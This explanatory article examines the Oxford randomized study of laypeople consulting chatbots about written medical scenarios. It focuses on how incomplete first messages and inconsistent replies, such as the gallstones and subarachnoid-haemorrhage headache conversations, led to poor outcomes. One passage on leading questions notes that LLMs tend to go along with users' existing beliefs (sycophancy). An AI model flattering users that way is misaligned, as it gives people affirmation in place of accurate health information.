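# How conversations between laypeople and chatbots broke down in the Oxford medical advice study

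## The experiment and its main results

The chatbots that people now consult about their health are large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to typed messages. In early 2026, ChatGPT alone received more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Health services have begun to consider chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. LLMs pass medical licensing exams, but exam questions are complete and well formed, and a worried person at home rarely asks questions like that.

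In a randomized study led from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical cases to assess. About three quarters of the participants used a chatbot. The study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, was published in *Nature Medicine*. The chatbots did well when they received the full text of a case directly, but the people using them did much worse. They were even less likely to name a plausible illness than participants who used a search engine or other resources they had at home.

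Earlier experiments cited in the paper gave reason to expect trouble. Radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and doctors with an LLM were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both cases, the AI alone did better than the assisted humans. The Oxford team studied laypeople and saved their conversations with the chatbots. The data include the case each participant read, the messages exchanged and the final answer, so one can trace information through a conversation and look for where it was lost.

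### What a participant did

Each participant first filled in a survey about their education, fluency in English, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with LLMs. The researchers then gave them one of ten written scenarios and told them to treat it as something that had happened to them at home. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms with a short history, some details of their life, and their medical history, including long-term conditions, smoking, drinking and diet. In one, a 20-year-old electrical engineering student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The researchers included more details than each case required so that participants had to work out which ones mattered, as they would with a real illness.

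Three of the four groups each had a chat window connected to one model. They had to use it at least once per scenario and could send as many messages as they liked. The interface did not reveal which model was answering. Members of the control group had no chat window and could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website.

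Participants then answered two questions, which they could see throughout. The first asked which healthcare service they needed. The study's term for this choice is the disposition, and it had five levels:

- self-care, for problems a patient can manage without expert help
- a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), for problems that need medical advice but no hurry
- urgent primary care, for a patient who must see a professional soon but does not need a hospital
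- accident and emergency (A&E), for hospital treatment
- an ambulance, for cases in which treatment has to start on the way to hospital

The second question asked participants to explain their first answer and name all the specific medical conditions they considered relevant. They answered in free text, with "suspected broken bone" given as an example of how specific to be, and also rated their confidence. After a second scenario, they completed a survey about which sources they had relied on and how much they trusted LLMs. Participants were paid £2.25.

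The researchers used written cases instead of studying people who were ill, to keep the risk to participants low. They acknowledge that this leaves out the stress and urgency of deciding about one's own symptoms.

### Recruitment and the four groups

The team recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, between 21 August and 14 October 2024, and stratified the sample so that each group resembled the UK adult population. The team randomly assigned 340 people to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 to use Meta's Llama 3, 314 to use Cohere's Command R+ and 301 to the control group. They chose GPT-4o because many people use it, Llama 3 because its openly available weights make it a likely base for specialized medical models, and Command R+ because it searches the internet before it answers.

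The researchers collected responses until each group had produced 600, with at most two from any one person. The authors loosely describe all 2,400 responses as conversations, but only the 1,800 from the chatbot groups involved an LLM in the experiment's chat window. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which reused the dataset to study the chatbots' manners, gives the figure of 1,800 and specifies that Llama 3 was the 70-billion-parameter version.

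The group sizes are uneven because the team had to replace some participants during data collection. The preregistered plan was 300 people per group, with two scenarios each. The team replaced 98 participants because some of the models timed out without replying, and another 13 because a software error had put them into more than one group. Dropouts are a more serious concern in a randomized study, because people who give up on a frustrating chatbot might differ from those who stay. After the initial survey stage, 101 people left, between 20 and 30 from each group, and Bean and colleagues found no link between group and dropout rate.

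### How doctors fixed the right answers

Seven doctors took part, five GPs and two intensive care specialists, with an average of 24 years in practice. The first drafts of the scenarios came from clinical summaries by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the body that writes treatment guidance for the NHS. Three of the doctors revised each draft until they all agreed on the disposition and thought it would be unambiguous to a trained professional. The ten cases were subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), pneumonia, gallstones, renal colic (the pain of a kidney stone), ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, allergic rhinitis and the common cold.

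The other four doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers. For each scenario, each doctor listed the diagnoses they would consider and the red-flag conditions, which are serious illnesses a doctor must keep in mind in such a case. The researchers merged the four lists and counted every condition on the merged list as relevant to that scenario. The doctors' lists always included the illness the scenario was based on, which is decent evidence that the texts were clear.

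The disposition question was scored more strictly than the conditions question. A disposition was right only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly, so a participant who picked A&E where the doctors wanted an ambulance scored the same as one who picked self-care. The researchers separately analysed whether people judged cases too urgent or not urgent enough. For conditions, one match with the list was enough, and wrong guesses alongside it were not penalised. A participant could therefore score on the headache scenario by naming meningitis, which was on the list, without thinking of a haemorrhage. In practice few people gained much by naming many conditions, since the average answer named 1.33. Software matched answers to the list, allowing spelling differences of up to 20% of the characters. Against 200 answers that the team scored by hand, its precision and recall were both 95.8%.

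### What the chatbots and the participants scored

The researchers tested whether the chatbots could do the task on their own. They gave each model the full scenario text and the participants' questions, with no human user in between, and collected 60 responses per scenario. They added this "chatbot alone" test after preregistration to help interpret the human results.

| Group | Chatbot alone: named a relevant condition | Chatbot alone: right disposition | Participants: average number of relevant conditions named (95% interval) |
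|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of cases and the correct disposition, or how urgently the patient needed care, in 56.3%. Random guessing among the five disposition options would give 20%, so the models judged urgency much better than chance but well below what would be expected of an expert.

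Participants using a chatbot did worse than the chatbots did on their own, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. For conditions, the drop was large and statistically significant with all three models. For dispositions, it was significant only with GPT-4o and Command R+. Llama 3 on its own chose the right disposition 48.8% of the time, and the gap between that and its users' score was small enough to be due to chance (P = 0.118). The results for conditions therefore fit the familiar summary of the study, that the chatbots could give the right answer but users failed to get it from them, much better than the results for dispositions do.

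In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg calls it somewhat misleading to say that the models do better alone, since people with expertise and experience of LLMs had probably written the queries. The prompts were in fact just the scenario text and the questions that participants also saw, with no worked examples. Schmid's objection still has some merit, because doctors wrote the scenario text and it gave the model every relevant symptom at once, which no patient does. The chatbot-alone score is best read as what a model could do with complete information, and the gap between it and the participants' score as everything lost in a real conversation.

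The comparison with the control group does not depend on any of this, because random assignment made the groups alike in everything but the source of help. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise online. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are successes divided by failures. At 47%, the control group's odds were about 0.89, and dividing by 1.76 gives about 0.50 for the chatbot users taken together, or one success for every two failures. The difference held for each of the three models separately (P < 0.001). Control participants were also 1.57 times more likely to name a dangerous, or "red-flag", condition.

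The four groups chose the right disposition at about the same rate, 43% overall, and none of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group (P values between 0.56 and 0.86). All four groups tended to undertriage, or judge cases less urgent than they were. Users of GPT-4o rated their cases slightly more urgent than the control group did, but the unadjusted P value of 0.023 would not be significant after correction for three comparisons, and the authors do not count it as a finding.

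Some people in the chatbot groups probably also searched the web or ignored the chatbot, though the closing survey suggests that most followed their instructions. Because the analysis keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, the experiment measures the effect of telling people to use a chatbot, which is roughly what a health service would do by offering one.

### Why "no better than the control group" is too mild

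The abstract gives both scores for the chatbot users and describes them as "both no better than the control group". That is true, but it covers two different results. There was no detectable difference on dispositions, while on conditions the chatbot users did significantly worse, as the body of the paper states plainly.

The milder wording was repeated more widely. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), has "No better than traditional methods" as the heading of its first finding, and Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) repeated the phrase from the abstract. In *Medical chatbots* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley made a stronger claim, that the bots were neither worse nor better than unaided lay people. That holds only for dispositions, and most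 of the control group had the help of a search engine. Science News correctly reported that people who searched the web did better at diagnosis, a difference that the senior author, Adam Mahdi, called statistically meaningful.

Bean and colleagues write on their project page that people are "better off not using chatbots", which goes further than their results support. The experiment supports the claim for understanding what might be wrong, at least with these models and these mostly common illnesses. For deciding where to seek care, it gives no reason to prefer either using or avoiding a chatbot. Bean and colleagues call this decision, the disposition, a key metric because what happens to a patient afterwards depends on reaching the right provider.

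### The thirty conversations the authors read

Scores alone cannot explain why people with a capable chatbot did badly. For that the researchers read transcripts. They drew 30 conversations at random, one for each combination of the three models and ten scenarios, and recorded four things about each:

1. whether the user's first message contained enough information to identify the condition
2. whether the user had supplied enough by the end of the conversation
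3. how accurate the model's suggestions were
4. whether the user followed the model's recommendation in the end

They also noted anything unusual in the way user and model dealt with each other.

Drawing one conversation for each combination of model and illness keeps any one model or illness from dominating the sample, but it leaves only one example of each combination. If the Llama 3 conversation about gallstones went wrong, the sample has no second one to help determine whether the model, the illness or that particular person was responsible.

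The sample of 30 covers only one in sixty of the 1,800 conversations. One clear transcript is enough to show that a kind of failure exists, but 30 give only a rough estimate of how often it happens. For instance, users left needed information out of the first message in 16 of the 30, and a standard 95% interval around that proportion runs from about 36% to about 70%. A rarer failure that occurs in one conversation out of twenty has roughly a one in five chance of not appearing in a sample of this size.

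The authors chose the transcripts printed in the paper as illustrations, so they show what can happen but not how often. The best known are two conversations about a sudden headache, both with GPT-4o and on the same scenario. The coded sample has only one conversation for that combination of model and scenario, so at least one of the two must come from outside it. The figures for how often the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition have a firmer basis, because the team used software to search all the conversations for such mentions.

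### The objection that the models are out of date

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were current when participants used them in late 2024 but not when the paper appeared, so one objection to the study is that the industry has since fixed the problem it describes. OpenAI made a similar argument in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times report. A company spokesperson said that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, which OpenAI has since phased out. Citing internal data, the spokesperson said current models make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

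The researchers describe their results as a lower bound and expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that higher scores will help users. Mahdi told Science News that "the problem was interaction with people." GPT-4o already named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full text of a scenario, so a lack of medical knowledge can explain little of the failure. A model with more knowledge might only widen the gap between what the chatbot can do and what people get from it.

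Later work supports parts of both positions. The newest models do diagnose very accurately when given complete information. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, gave eight models 400 real hospital cases in Chinese and English, rewritten in six styles of speech. On the Chinese versions, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon put the correct diagnosis first in about 97% to 99% of cases, whatever the style. This test was stricter than Oxford's, which accepted any condition on the doctors' list. But the models received all the facts in a single message, and Xia limits the conclusion to that situation.

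Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), however, found no overall improvement from older to newer ChatGPT models in judging urgency. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, they tested 22 models on 45 cases that real people had described online, asking each model to choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, one of the latest models tested, was wrong in 217 of 450 trials, and in all but one of those it advised more urgent care than the case needed. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study shows little about whether newer models miss them. The last tests date from January 2026.

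OpenAI's claim about follow-up questions bears most directly on the Oxford result, since a chatbot that asks questions can recover what a user leaves out. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues looked at this in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (July 2026), using models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message and reveal the danger only later. In 8 of 12 runs, the first reply asked three or more questions relevant to urgency. In 9 of 12, the first reply also gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything, and a patient who stops reading there never gets to the questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced that number from 9 to 0, so at least some of the problem lies in how developers set the models up. The sample is tiny, though, and the patients' messages came from scripts or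 another LLM.

None of these three studies had laypeople use a newer model, which would be needed to test the authors' doubt. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the Oxford team was planning a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time.

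## The gallstones conversation: symptoms the user left out

Bean and colleagues printed a conversation between Command R+ and a participant assigned the gallstones scenario to show how an incomplete description can mislead a chatbot. VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, an article about the study's preprint, quotes the participant's message. It begins "I get severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour", and the participant adds that the pain can cause vomiting and seems to coincide with a takeaway. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the final answer.

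In a note on the transcript, Bean and colleagues write that the participant left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which may point towards gallstones. VentureBeat and The Star repeat the list, although the participant did call the pain severe. Perhaps the scenario conveys the severity more fully than that one word. The location is certainly missing, and "I get" suggests more than one attack but not how many.

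### What a doctor would learn from the missing details

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile and squeezes it into the gut after a meal, especially a fatty one. If a gallstone blocks the way out, the squeezing hurts. The takeaway meal was therefore a useful clue, and a doctor who heard about it would want to know the user's other symptoms.

In everyday English, "stomach pain" can mean pain anywhere between the ribs and the groin. Gallstones usually cause pain in the upper abdomen, in the middle or on the right just below the ribs, and it can spread to the back or the right shoulder blade. Indigestion also causes discomfort in the upper middle of the abdomen, so a doctor cannot always tell the two apart by location. But a doctor would suspect the gallbladder if the pain were on the right, or a kidney stone if it ran from the side of the back down to the groin.

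Severity helps distinguish gallstones from indigestion, which people more often describe as burning, fullness or discomfort. A gallstone attack can be so painful that the person can do nothing else until it passes. People mean different things by "severe", so doctors often ask patients to rate the pain out of ten or say what it stops them from doing.

A single bout of pain and vomiting after a takeaway could be food poisoning, but repeated attacks with pain-free days or weeks between them fit gallstones much better. Pain that continues for many hours, particularly with a fever or yellowing skin, can mean an inflamed or infected gallbladder, which needs hospital treatment.

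The message described attacks of severe pain with vomiting, linked to takeaway food. Even without the missing details, that could well make a doctor think of gallstones, or at least ask where it hurts. Command R+ could have mentioned gallstones alongside indigestion. A fuller message would probably have helped, since the model usually named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario. But a single transcript cannot show how it would have answered a different message.

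Doctors get such details by asking for them, which is called taking a history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the one finally accepted. Chatbot users don't provide a letter from another doctor, but the study shows how much a doctor can learn before any examination or test.

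Hua and colleagues listed the questions a chatbot should ask in one case from their own experiment, a 60-year-old man with nausea and upper abdominal pain. The list includes where exactly the pain is, how severe it is, when it began, whether it is constant or comes and goes, and whether it spreads to the jaw, arm or back. It also includes fever, bleeding, alcohol, and any history of ulcers, gallstones or heart disease. Some of the questions are about the heart because a heart attack can feel like stomach pain.

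*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes how emergency department staff decide who can safely wait. The same complaint can be much more or less urgent depending on its onset, its severity, any accompanying symptoms and the patient's medical history, and staff learn much of this from a short interview. Because time is limited, they look for the facts that could change their decision and leave the full history for later.

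### How often first messages were incomplete

The user's first message gave only partial information in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read (53%, 95% interval roughly 36% to 70%). In 7 of those 16 (44%, 95% interval about 23% to 67%), the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. In the other 9 (30% of the sample), the user added no more symptoms.

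The seven users who added symptoms may still have left out the one that mattered. The count also includes both users who answered a chatbot's question and users who volunteered a symptom, so it is a poor measure of how well the chatbots' questions worked.

Whether a message contains enough information is also partly a matter of judgement. The gallstones message, which mentions vomiting and takeaway meals, is a borderline case.

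### Why users did not cause half the errors

In a New York Times report, *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (2026), Rosenbluth writes that about half the time, mistakes "appeared to be the result of user error" (quoted from the version reprinted in The Star). Some readers will have concluded from this that users were to blame for half of what went wrong.

The figure presumably comes from the 16 conversations out of 30. But that is a share of conversations, many of which may have contained no mistake. To find the share of mistakes that users caused, one would have to work out what went wrong in each conversation that ended in a wrong answer.

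An incomplete first message can still lead to a good suggestion, because the user may add the missing facts or the chatbot may manage without them. Software searches of all the conversations found that the chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two thirds of them. The remaining third is smaller than the share of conversations that, on the sample's estimate, began with an incomplete message, so some of those messages must have led to a relevant suggestion. A conversation can also go wrong after a complete message, because the chatbot may give bad advice or the participant may ignore good advice.

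"User error" is also a harsh description of what these participants did. Bean and colleagues said in the university's press release that users often didn't know what information they should provide. Someone with no medical training has little reason to know that which side the pain is on matters more than the patient's diet. Even a small omission can affect the chatbot's advice, as with the headache patient who did not mention that the pain had come on suddenly.

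### Closed questions and withheld facts

Some participants limited what the chatbot could tell them by the way they asked. Bean and colleagues report that several users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A user who asks this gives a guess instead of the symptoms a doctor would want, and the chatbot can answer with "possibly" and a paragraph about stress without mentioning any other explanation.

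The scenarios contained many details that could lead participants to guess wrong. VentureBeat points out that the student with the sudden headache drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams. A participant who blames the exams and asks only about stress may get a sensible answer about stress, even though the student has a bleed around the brain.

People also ask leading questions about their own health. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, using an LLM to label the messages. About 23% of the messages that asked about treatment contained a leading question, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition rather than which drug would be best. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of these messages. One thought 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other thought 28 did, but they agreed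 on only 18. Leading questions are risky because LLMs tend to go along with what a user already seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. These figures cover only questions about treatment, so they do not show how often people ask leading questions about a diagnosis.

One participant in the Oxford study appears to have withheld information on purpose and later used it to check the conditions the chatbot had suggested. If a suggested condition would explain a symptom the chatbot was not told about, the user has a reason to take the suggestion more seriously. But withholding the symptom also gives the chatbot less information to work with. If the right condition is not among its suggestions, the withheld symptom can show that they are wrong, but it cannot help the chatbot find the right one unless the user shares it.

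### Who should complete the picture

Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, told the New York Times that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, and that the burden should not necessarily fall on users to write the perfect question. In Riddle's NPR report, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Bean says that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model", whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient might not think to mention.

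Others want to teach the public. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026), Flashman, chief digital officer of the UK organisation Patient Safety Learning, argues that people need to learn how to use commercial AI tools. Flashman accepts that the NHS has no obvious mandate to teach them. But patients now use chatbots for questions they once put to Google, and Flashman asks whether the NHS should help them do so more safely. The American broadcaster GBH covers the same subject in Bedford and Lopez's *Harvard physician shares how to talk to AI about your health* (2026), an interview with the doctor and AI researcher Adam Rodman.

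Rodman's advice in Riddle is more restrictive. It discourages people from using AI to decide whether they have an emergency, and recommends it for preparing for a doctor's appointment or understanding one afterwards. Following this advice would avoid much of the problem in the gallstones conversation, because a doctor would still ask the questions. But it would not help someone deciding whether to see a doctor, as the Oxford participants had to.

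The gallstones conversation lends some support to teaching users how to describe their symptoms. Anyone can learn to report where a pain is, how bad it is and how often it comes, without knowing what a gallbladder does. Teaching people to mention facts that seem unrelated to the problem is much harder. In one of Hua and colleagues' cases, a patient with a sore calf has recently been on a long journey and takes hormonal contraception, both of which make a blood clot more likely. Someone who thinks they have pulled a muscle has no reason to bring up contraception, so the doctor or the chatbot has to ask.

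Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that LLMs need well-written prompts to produce good answers. But Volkheimer also pointed out that clinicians learn to ask questions in a particular, rather repetitive way because patients leave out details they don't know are relevant and sometimes lie out of embarrassment. Volkheimer thinks a company whose customers don't do what it wants should ask why before blaming them.

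OpenAI replies that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, but it gives no baseline rate for that comparison. If the old model asked a question in 5% of conversations, the new ones would ask in 30%, and if it asked in 15%, they would ask in 90%. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the models ask the right questions or ask them before giving advice.

Hua and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reply from July 2026 to a user who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply listed symptoms, gave advice about fluids and bland food, and provided a long list of warning signs before ending with four reasonable questions, including one about major medical conditions.

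### A randomized test of chatbots that ask first

The best evidence for Bean's view comes from a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues' *SymptomAI* (2026). The researchers built a symptom-checking chatbot on Google's Gemini model and offered it to US users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026. Participants described symptoms of their own, and 13,917 of them completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions:

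- a user-guided chat, in which the model had instructions only to keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses
- a fixed interview, in which the model asked a set list of standard medical questions in no more than six turns
- a flexible interview, in which the model gathered the same kind of information but could choose its wording and skip irrelevant questions
- an open interview, in which the model chose its own questions and updated its list of diagnoses at every turn
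- an open interview in which the model gave its list only at the end

The fixed interview included questions about the location, onset, severity, quality and frequency of the symptoms, what made them better or worse, and any existing risk factors. These questions would have covered all three details the gallstones participant left out.

The researchers asked participants, either straight after the conversation or two weeks later, to report any diagnosis they had received from a healthcare provider, and 1,228 people did. They counted the chatbot as correct if that diagnosis matched one of the top five on its list.

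All four interview versions did significantly better than the user-guided chat. The two based on standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time and the two open interviews 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.235). Breda and colleagues report that the interviews' average accuracy was "27.57% higher" than the user-guided chat's. The benefit of asking is substantial whether they mean a relative increase, which would put the user-guided chat's accuracy at roughly 59%, or percentage points, which would put it at roughly 47%.

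The accuracy figures depend on the participants who reported a diagnosis, fewer than one in ten of those who completed a conversation. Breda and colleagues found that this group closely resembled the others in age, gender and weight. They also tested the system on 1,509 people from a general US survey panel. The right diagnosis was among the top five 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users. Some of the reported diagnoses may have been wrong or out of date. Some participants had probably lived with a chronic illness for years and could describe it better than a new patient. Google was also evaluating its own system, so a replication by an outside group would be valuable.

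A bigger limitation in comparing this experiment with Oxford is that the researchers scored the chatbot's list of possible illnesses, not the participant's conclusion. Oxford participants often left a correct suggestion out of their final answer, and better questions at the start might not prevent that. A list of five possible illnesses could even make the choice harder. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor Oxford results largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from laypeople, which is more than Bean and colleagues established. The Google experiment shows that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out, but not how much better the users' own decisions would become.

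### When the chatbot does not ask the right question

A chatbot can also ask several questions and miss the important one. Hua and colleagues used a short instruction to make chatbots ask questions before giving self-care advice. They call the difference between a patient's vague first complaint and a description a doctor could use the "preformulation gap". In most of their runs, the patient's messages followed a script, so the important facts eventually came out whatever the chatbot asked.

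For two of the cases, the researchers therefore had another LLM play the patient and give medical facts only when the chatbot asked for them. One of these patients is vomiting, has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to a life-threatening complication. The diabetes came up before the patient was due to reveal the missed injection in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the calf-pain case, the long car journey came up in all six runs.

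Six runs per case are far too few to compare the two conditions, but they show that a chatbot can ask questions first and still miss the decisive fact. The wording of the instruction may be part of the reason. According to the researchers' summary, it told the model to ask about age, location, severity, timing, the course of the symptoms and danger signs. The summary doesn't mention long-term illness or medication, whereas Google's fixed interview did include existing risk factors. An instruction like this one would probably have been enough for the gallstones patient, who left out location, severity and frequency.

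The chatbots were also more likely to ask questions when the first message sounded alarming. When the scripted patient opened with chest pain, all three models gave emergency warnings and asked questions even without the instruction. When the 60-year-old man with upper abdominal pain opened by saying that his stomach hurt and he felt nauseous, two of the three started with self-care advice, and one of those two suggested a heating pad and ginger tea. A message about stomach pains after a takeaway sounds similarly harmless, so chatbots may be least likely to ask questions before answering in cases like gallstones.

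### Would people with real symptoms leave out less?

The Oxford participants read about symptoms they did not feel. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI evaluation at Stanford University, objected in The Star that people may talk to a chatbot differently when the question is about their own health. After small pilot studies, the researchers had tried to make the cases feel more personal by rewriting the scenarios in the second person, so that participants read "you have" a headache instead of reading about someone else's.

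The artificial setting could have made omissions more common than they are in real life. Someone with gallstones feels where it hurts and does not have to remember it from a text. They also have more reason to make an effort than a participant paid £2.25, and they can answer questions about details that a written scenario leaves out.

But it could also have made omissions less common, because the scenario gave participants a clear account of the symptoms, in words that doctors had checked, along with the medical history. Real patients have to notice and describe their symptoms themselves, possibly while frightened or in great pain. They may be embarrassed, or may have forgotten when the problem started. Volkheimer makes a similar point in VentureBeat, saying that a person in blinding pain would not write great prompts, but that even these comfortable participants left out details.

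The study therefore probably exaggerates how often real patients leave out things they can feel, such as where the pain is and how bad it is. But it may underestimate how often they leave out things they have to recognise as relevant, such as an old illness, a medicine or a pattern over several months. Two of the three details missing from the gallstones conversation are things a patient would feel, so a real patient might have done somewhat better there.

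Short, incomplete messages also appear in records of real conversations. In the collection that Paruchuri and colleagues studied, the average user message was 24 tokens (the words and word fragments that an LLM processes), or somewhat under 20 words. The gallstones message had 22 words. Paruchuri and colleagues also describe users who asked for a diagnosis or treatment first and supplied important details later. One asked how to lower a laboratory test result, and only afterwards mentioned that a doctor thought the cause was genetic and that nothing could be done about it.

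In 55% of these conversations, the user sent one message and didn't respond to the chatbot's reply, so any follow-up question went unanswered. Some users had no need to respond, since the collection includes general questions such as what a vasectomy is. The conversations also come from older datasets, with chatbots that may have given users less reason to reply. Paruchuri and colleagues suspect that people were more guarded because they knew that others might read what they wrote.

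Such records cannot provide a real-world equivalent of the 16 out of 30 figure, because nobody knows what symptoms the users had. The Oxford researchers could compare users' messages with the scenario, which is an advantage of using invented cases.

The Google experiment avoids part of this difficulty. Its participants described their own symptoms and were randomly assigned either to be interviewed by the chatbot or to lead the conversation themselves. The interviews made a large difference to the accuracy of the diagnoses, when they should have made little if people with real symptoms volunteered everything that mattered. Real patients evidently leave out useful information too, though nobody has yet measured how often.

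## The two headache conversations: similar messages, opposite advice

An omitted detail may also explain the study's most widely reported example. Two participants with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, typed similar messages to GPT-4o, which advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistent responses to messages with similar meanings. But the messages differ on how quickly the pain began, a detail doctors consider very important.

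### Why doctors ask how fast a headache came on

A subarachnoid haemorrhage is a bleed into the fluid-filled space around the brain and spinal cord. According to NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, it affects between 2 and 20 people in 100,000 each year and accounts for about 5% of strokes. In around 80% of cases the blood comes from a burst aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Many patients die, and survivors often have severe disabilities. The median age of patients is between 50 and 60, so the 20-year-old student in the scenario is unusually young.

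The pain starts abruptly because blood enters the space abruptly. University Hospitals Birmingham's *Thunderclap headache pathway*, a guideline for clinicians, describes pain that goes from nothing to its maximum in a few minutes. Migraines and tension headaches usually build up more slowly, so the speed of onset helps doctors distinguish a bleed from these much more common causes. Severity is less useful because a migraine can also be excruciating and a bleed can cause a fairly mild headache. The Medical Protection Society's *NICE advice for subarachnoid haemorrhage updated following input from MPS* describes how a warning about milder headaches was added to the guidance for doctors in 2020.

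When someone has a recent, severe and unexplained headache, NICE tells doctors to be highly suspicious of a subarachnoid haemorrhage and to find out how quickly the pain began and how long it took to peak. A sudden, severe headache that peaks within about one to five minutes is a red flag. Most people who have one do not have a bleed, but NICE says this should not put doctors off investigating. Other signs include a stiff neck, discomfort from light, vomiting and reduced consciousness. A doctor outside hospital who suspects a bleed should send the patient to an emergency department immediately.

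### The two messages side by side

In the scenario text, participants play a patient who is "suddenly experiencing a really severe headache", so both users had been told that the headache started suddenly. The table compares their messages and GPT-4o's replies, as printed in The Star.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "a terrible headache" | "the worst headache ever" |
| Onset | no mention | "suddenly developed", then "It came on suddenly" |
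| Neck | "my neck is stiff so I can't look down" | "my neck is stiff" |
| Light | "the light hurts my eyes" | "I cannot stand the light" |
| Concentration | no mention | "I can't concentrate" |
| Question | none | "What action should I take?" |
| Causes GPT-4o suggested | migraine or tension headache | meningitis or brain haemorrhage |
| GPT-4o's advice | rest in a dark, quiet room, drink fluids and consider "over-the-counter pain relief" | go to the emergency room or call emergency services |

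The first reply ended by advising the user to see a healthcare professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. GPT-4o did not ask any questions, such as when the headache had started.

The second user gave more information and mentioned the sudden onset twice, but the first user described the stiff neck more precisely. Bending the neck forward stretches the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, which hurts if blood or an infection has irritated them. NICE lists limited or painful bending of the neck as a sign of subarachnoid haemorrhage, and a patient who cannot look down may well have this sign.

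Press accounts reduced these differences to one or two phrases. Science News contrasted "terrible headache" with "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", which at least includes the sudden onset. Riddle, reporting for NPR, mentioned only that one user had described the worst headache they had ever had, so a reader would conclude that the word "worst" had changed the chatbot's advice.

### Where the aspirin came from

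Riddle also wrote that the first user "was told to take aspirin and stay home". GPT-4o suggested "over-the-counter pain relief" without naming a drug, which in Britain could mean paracetamol, ibuprofen or aspirin. The NHS's *Headaches* page recommends paracetamol or ibuprofen for ordinary headaches.

Recommending aspirin to someone with a possible haemorrhage would have been a second mistake, on top of failing to send them to hospital. The NHS's *What aspirin is for* explains that aspirin makes people bleed more easily. Doctors do give it for strokes caused by a clot, but NICE tells them to wait until a scan has ruled out bleeding in the brain.

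It is uncertain how much harm a dose of aspirin would do. *Prehemorrhage antiplatelet use in aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage and impact on clinical outcome* covers 1,033 patients treated at two European centres. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the severity of the bleed, those who had been taking aspirin beforehand had 1.8 times the odds of a poor outcome six months later (95% interval 1.08 to 3.02). In *Evaluating the safety of early surgery for ruptured intracranial aneurysms*, however, patients on long-term aspirin were in no worse condition than other patients when they arrived at hospital. It also cites an earlier study in which aspirin users had a second bleed more often. All these patients were taking aspirin before the bleed, so the findings are weak evidence about someone who takes a tablet or two for the pain afterwards.

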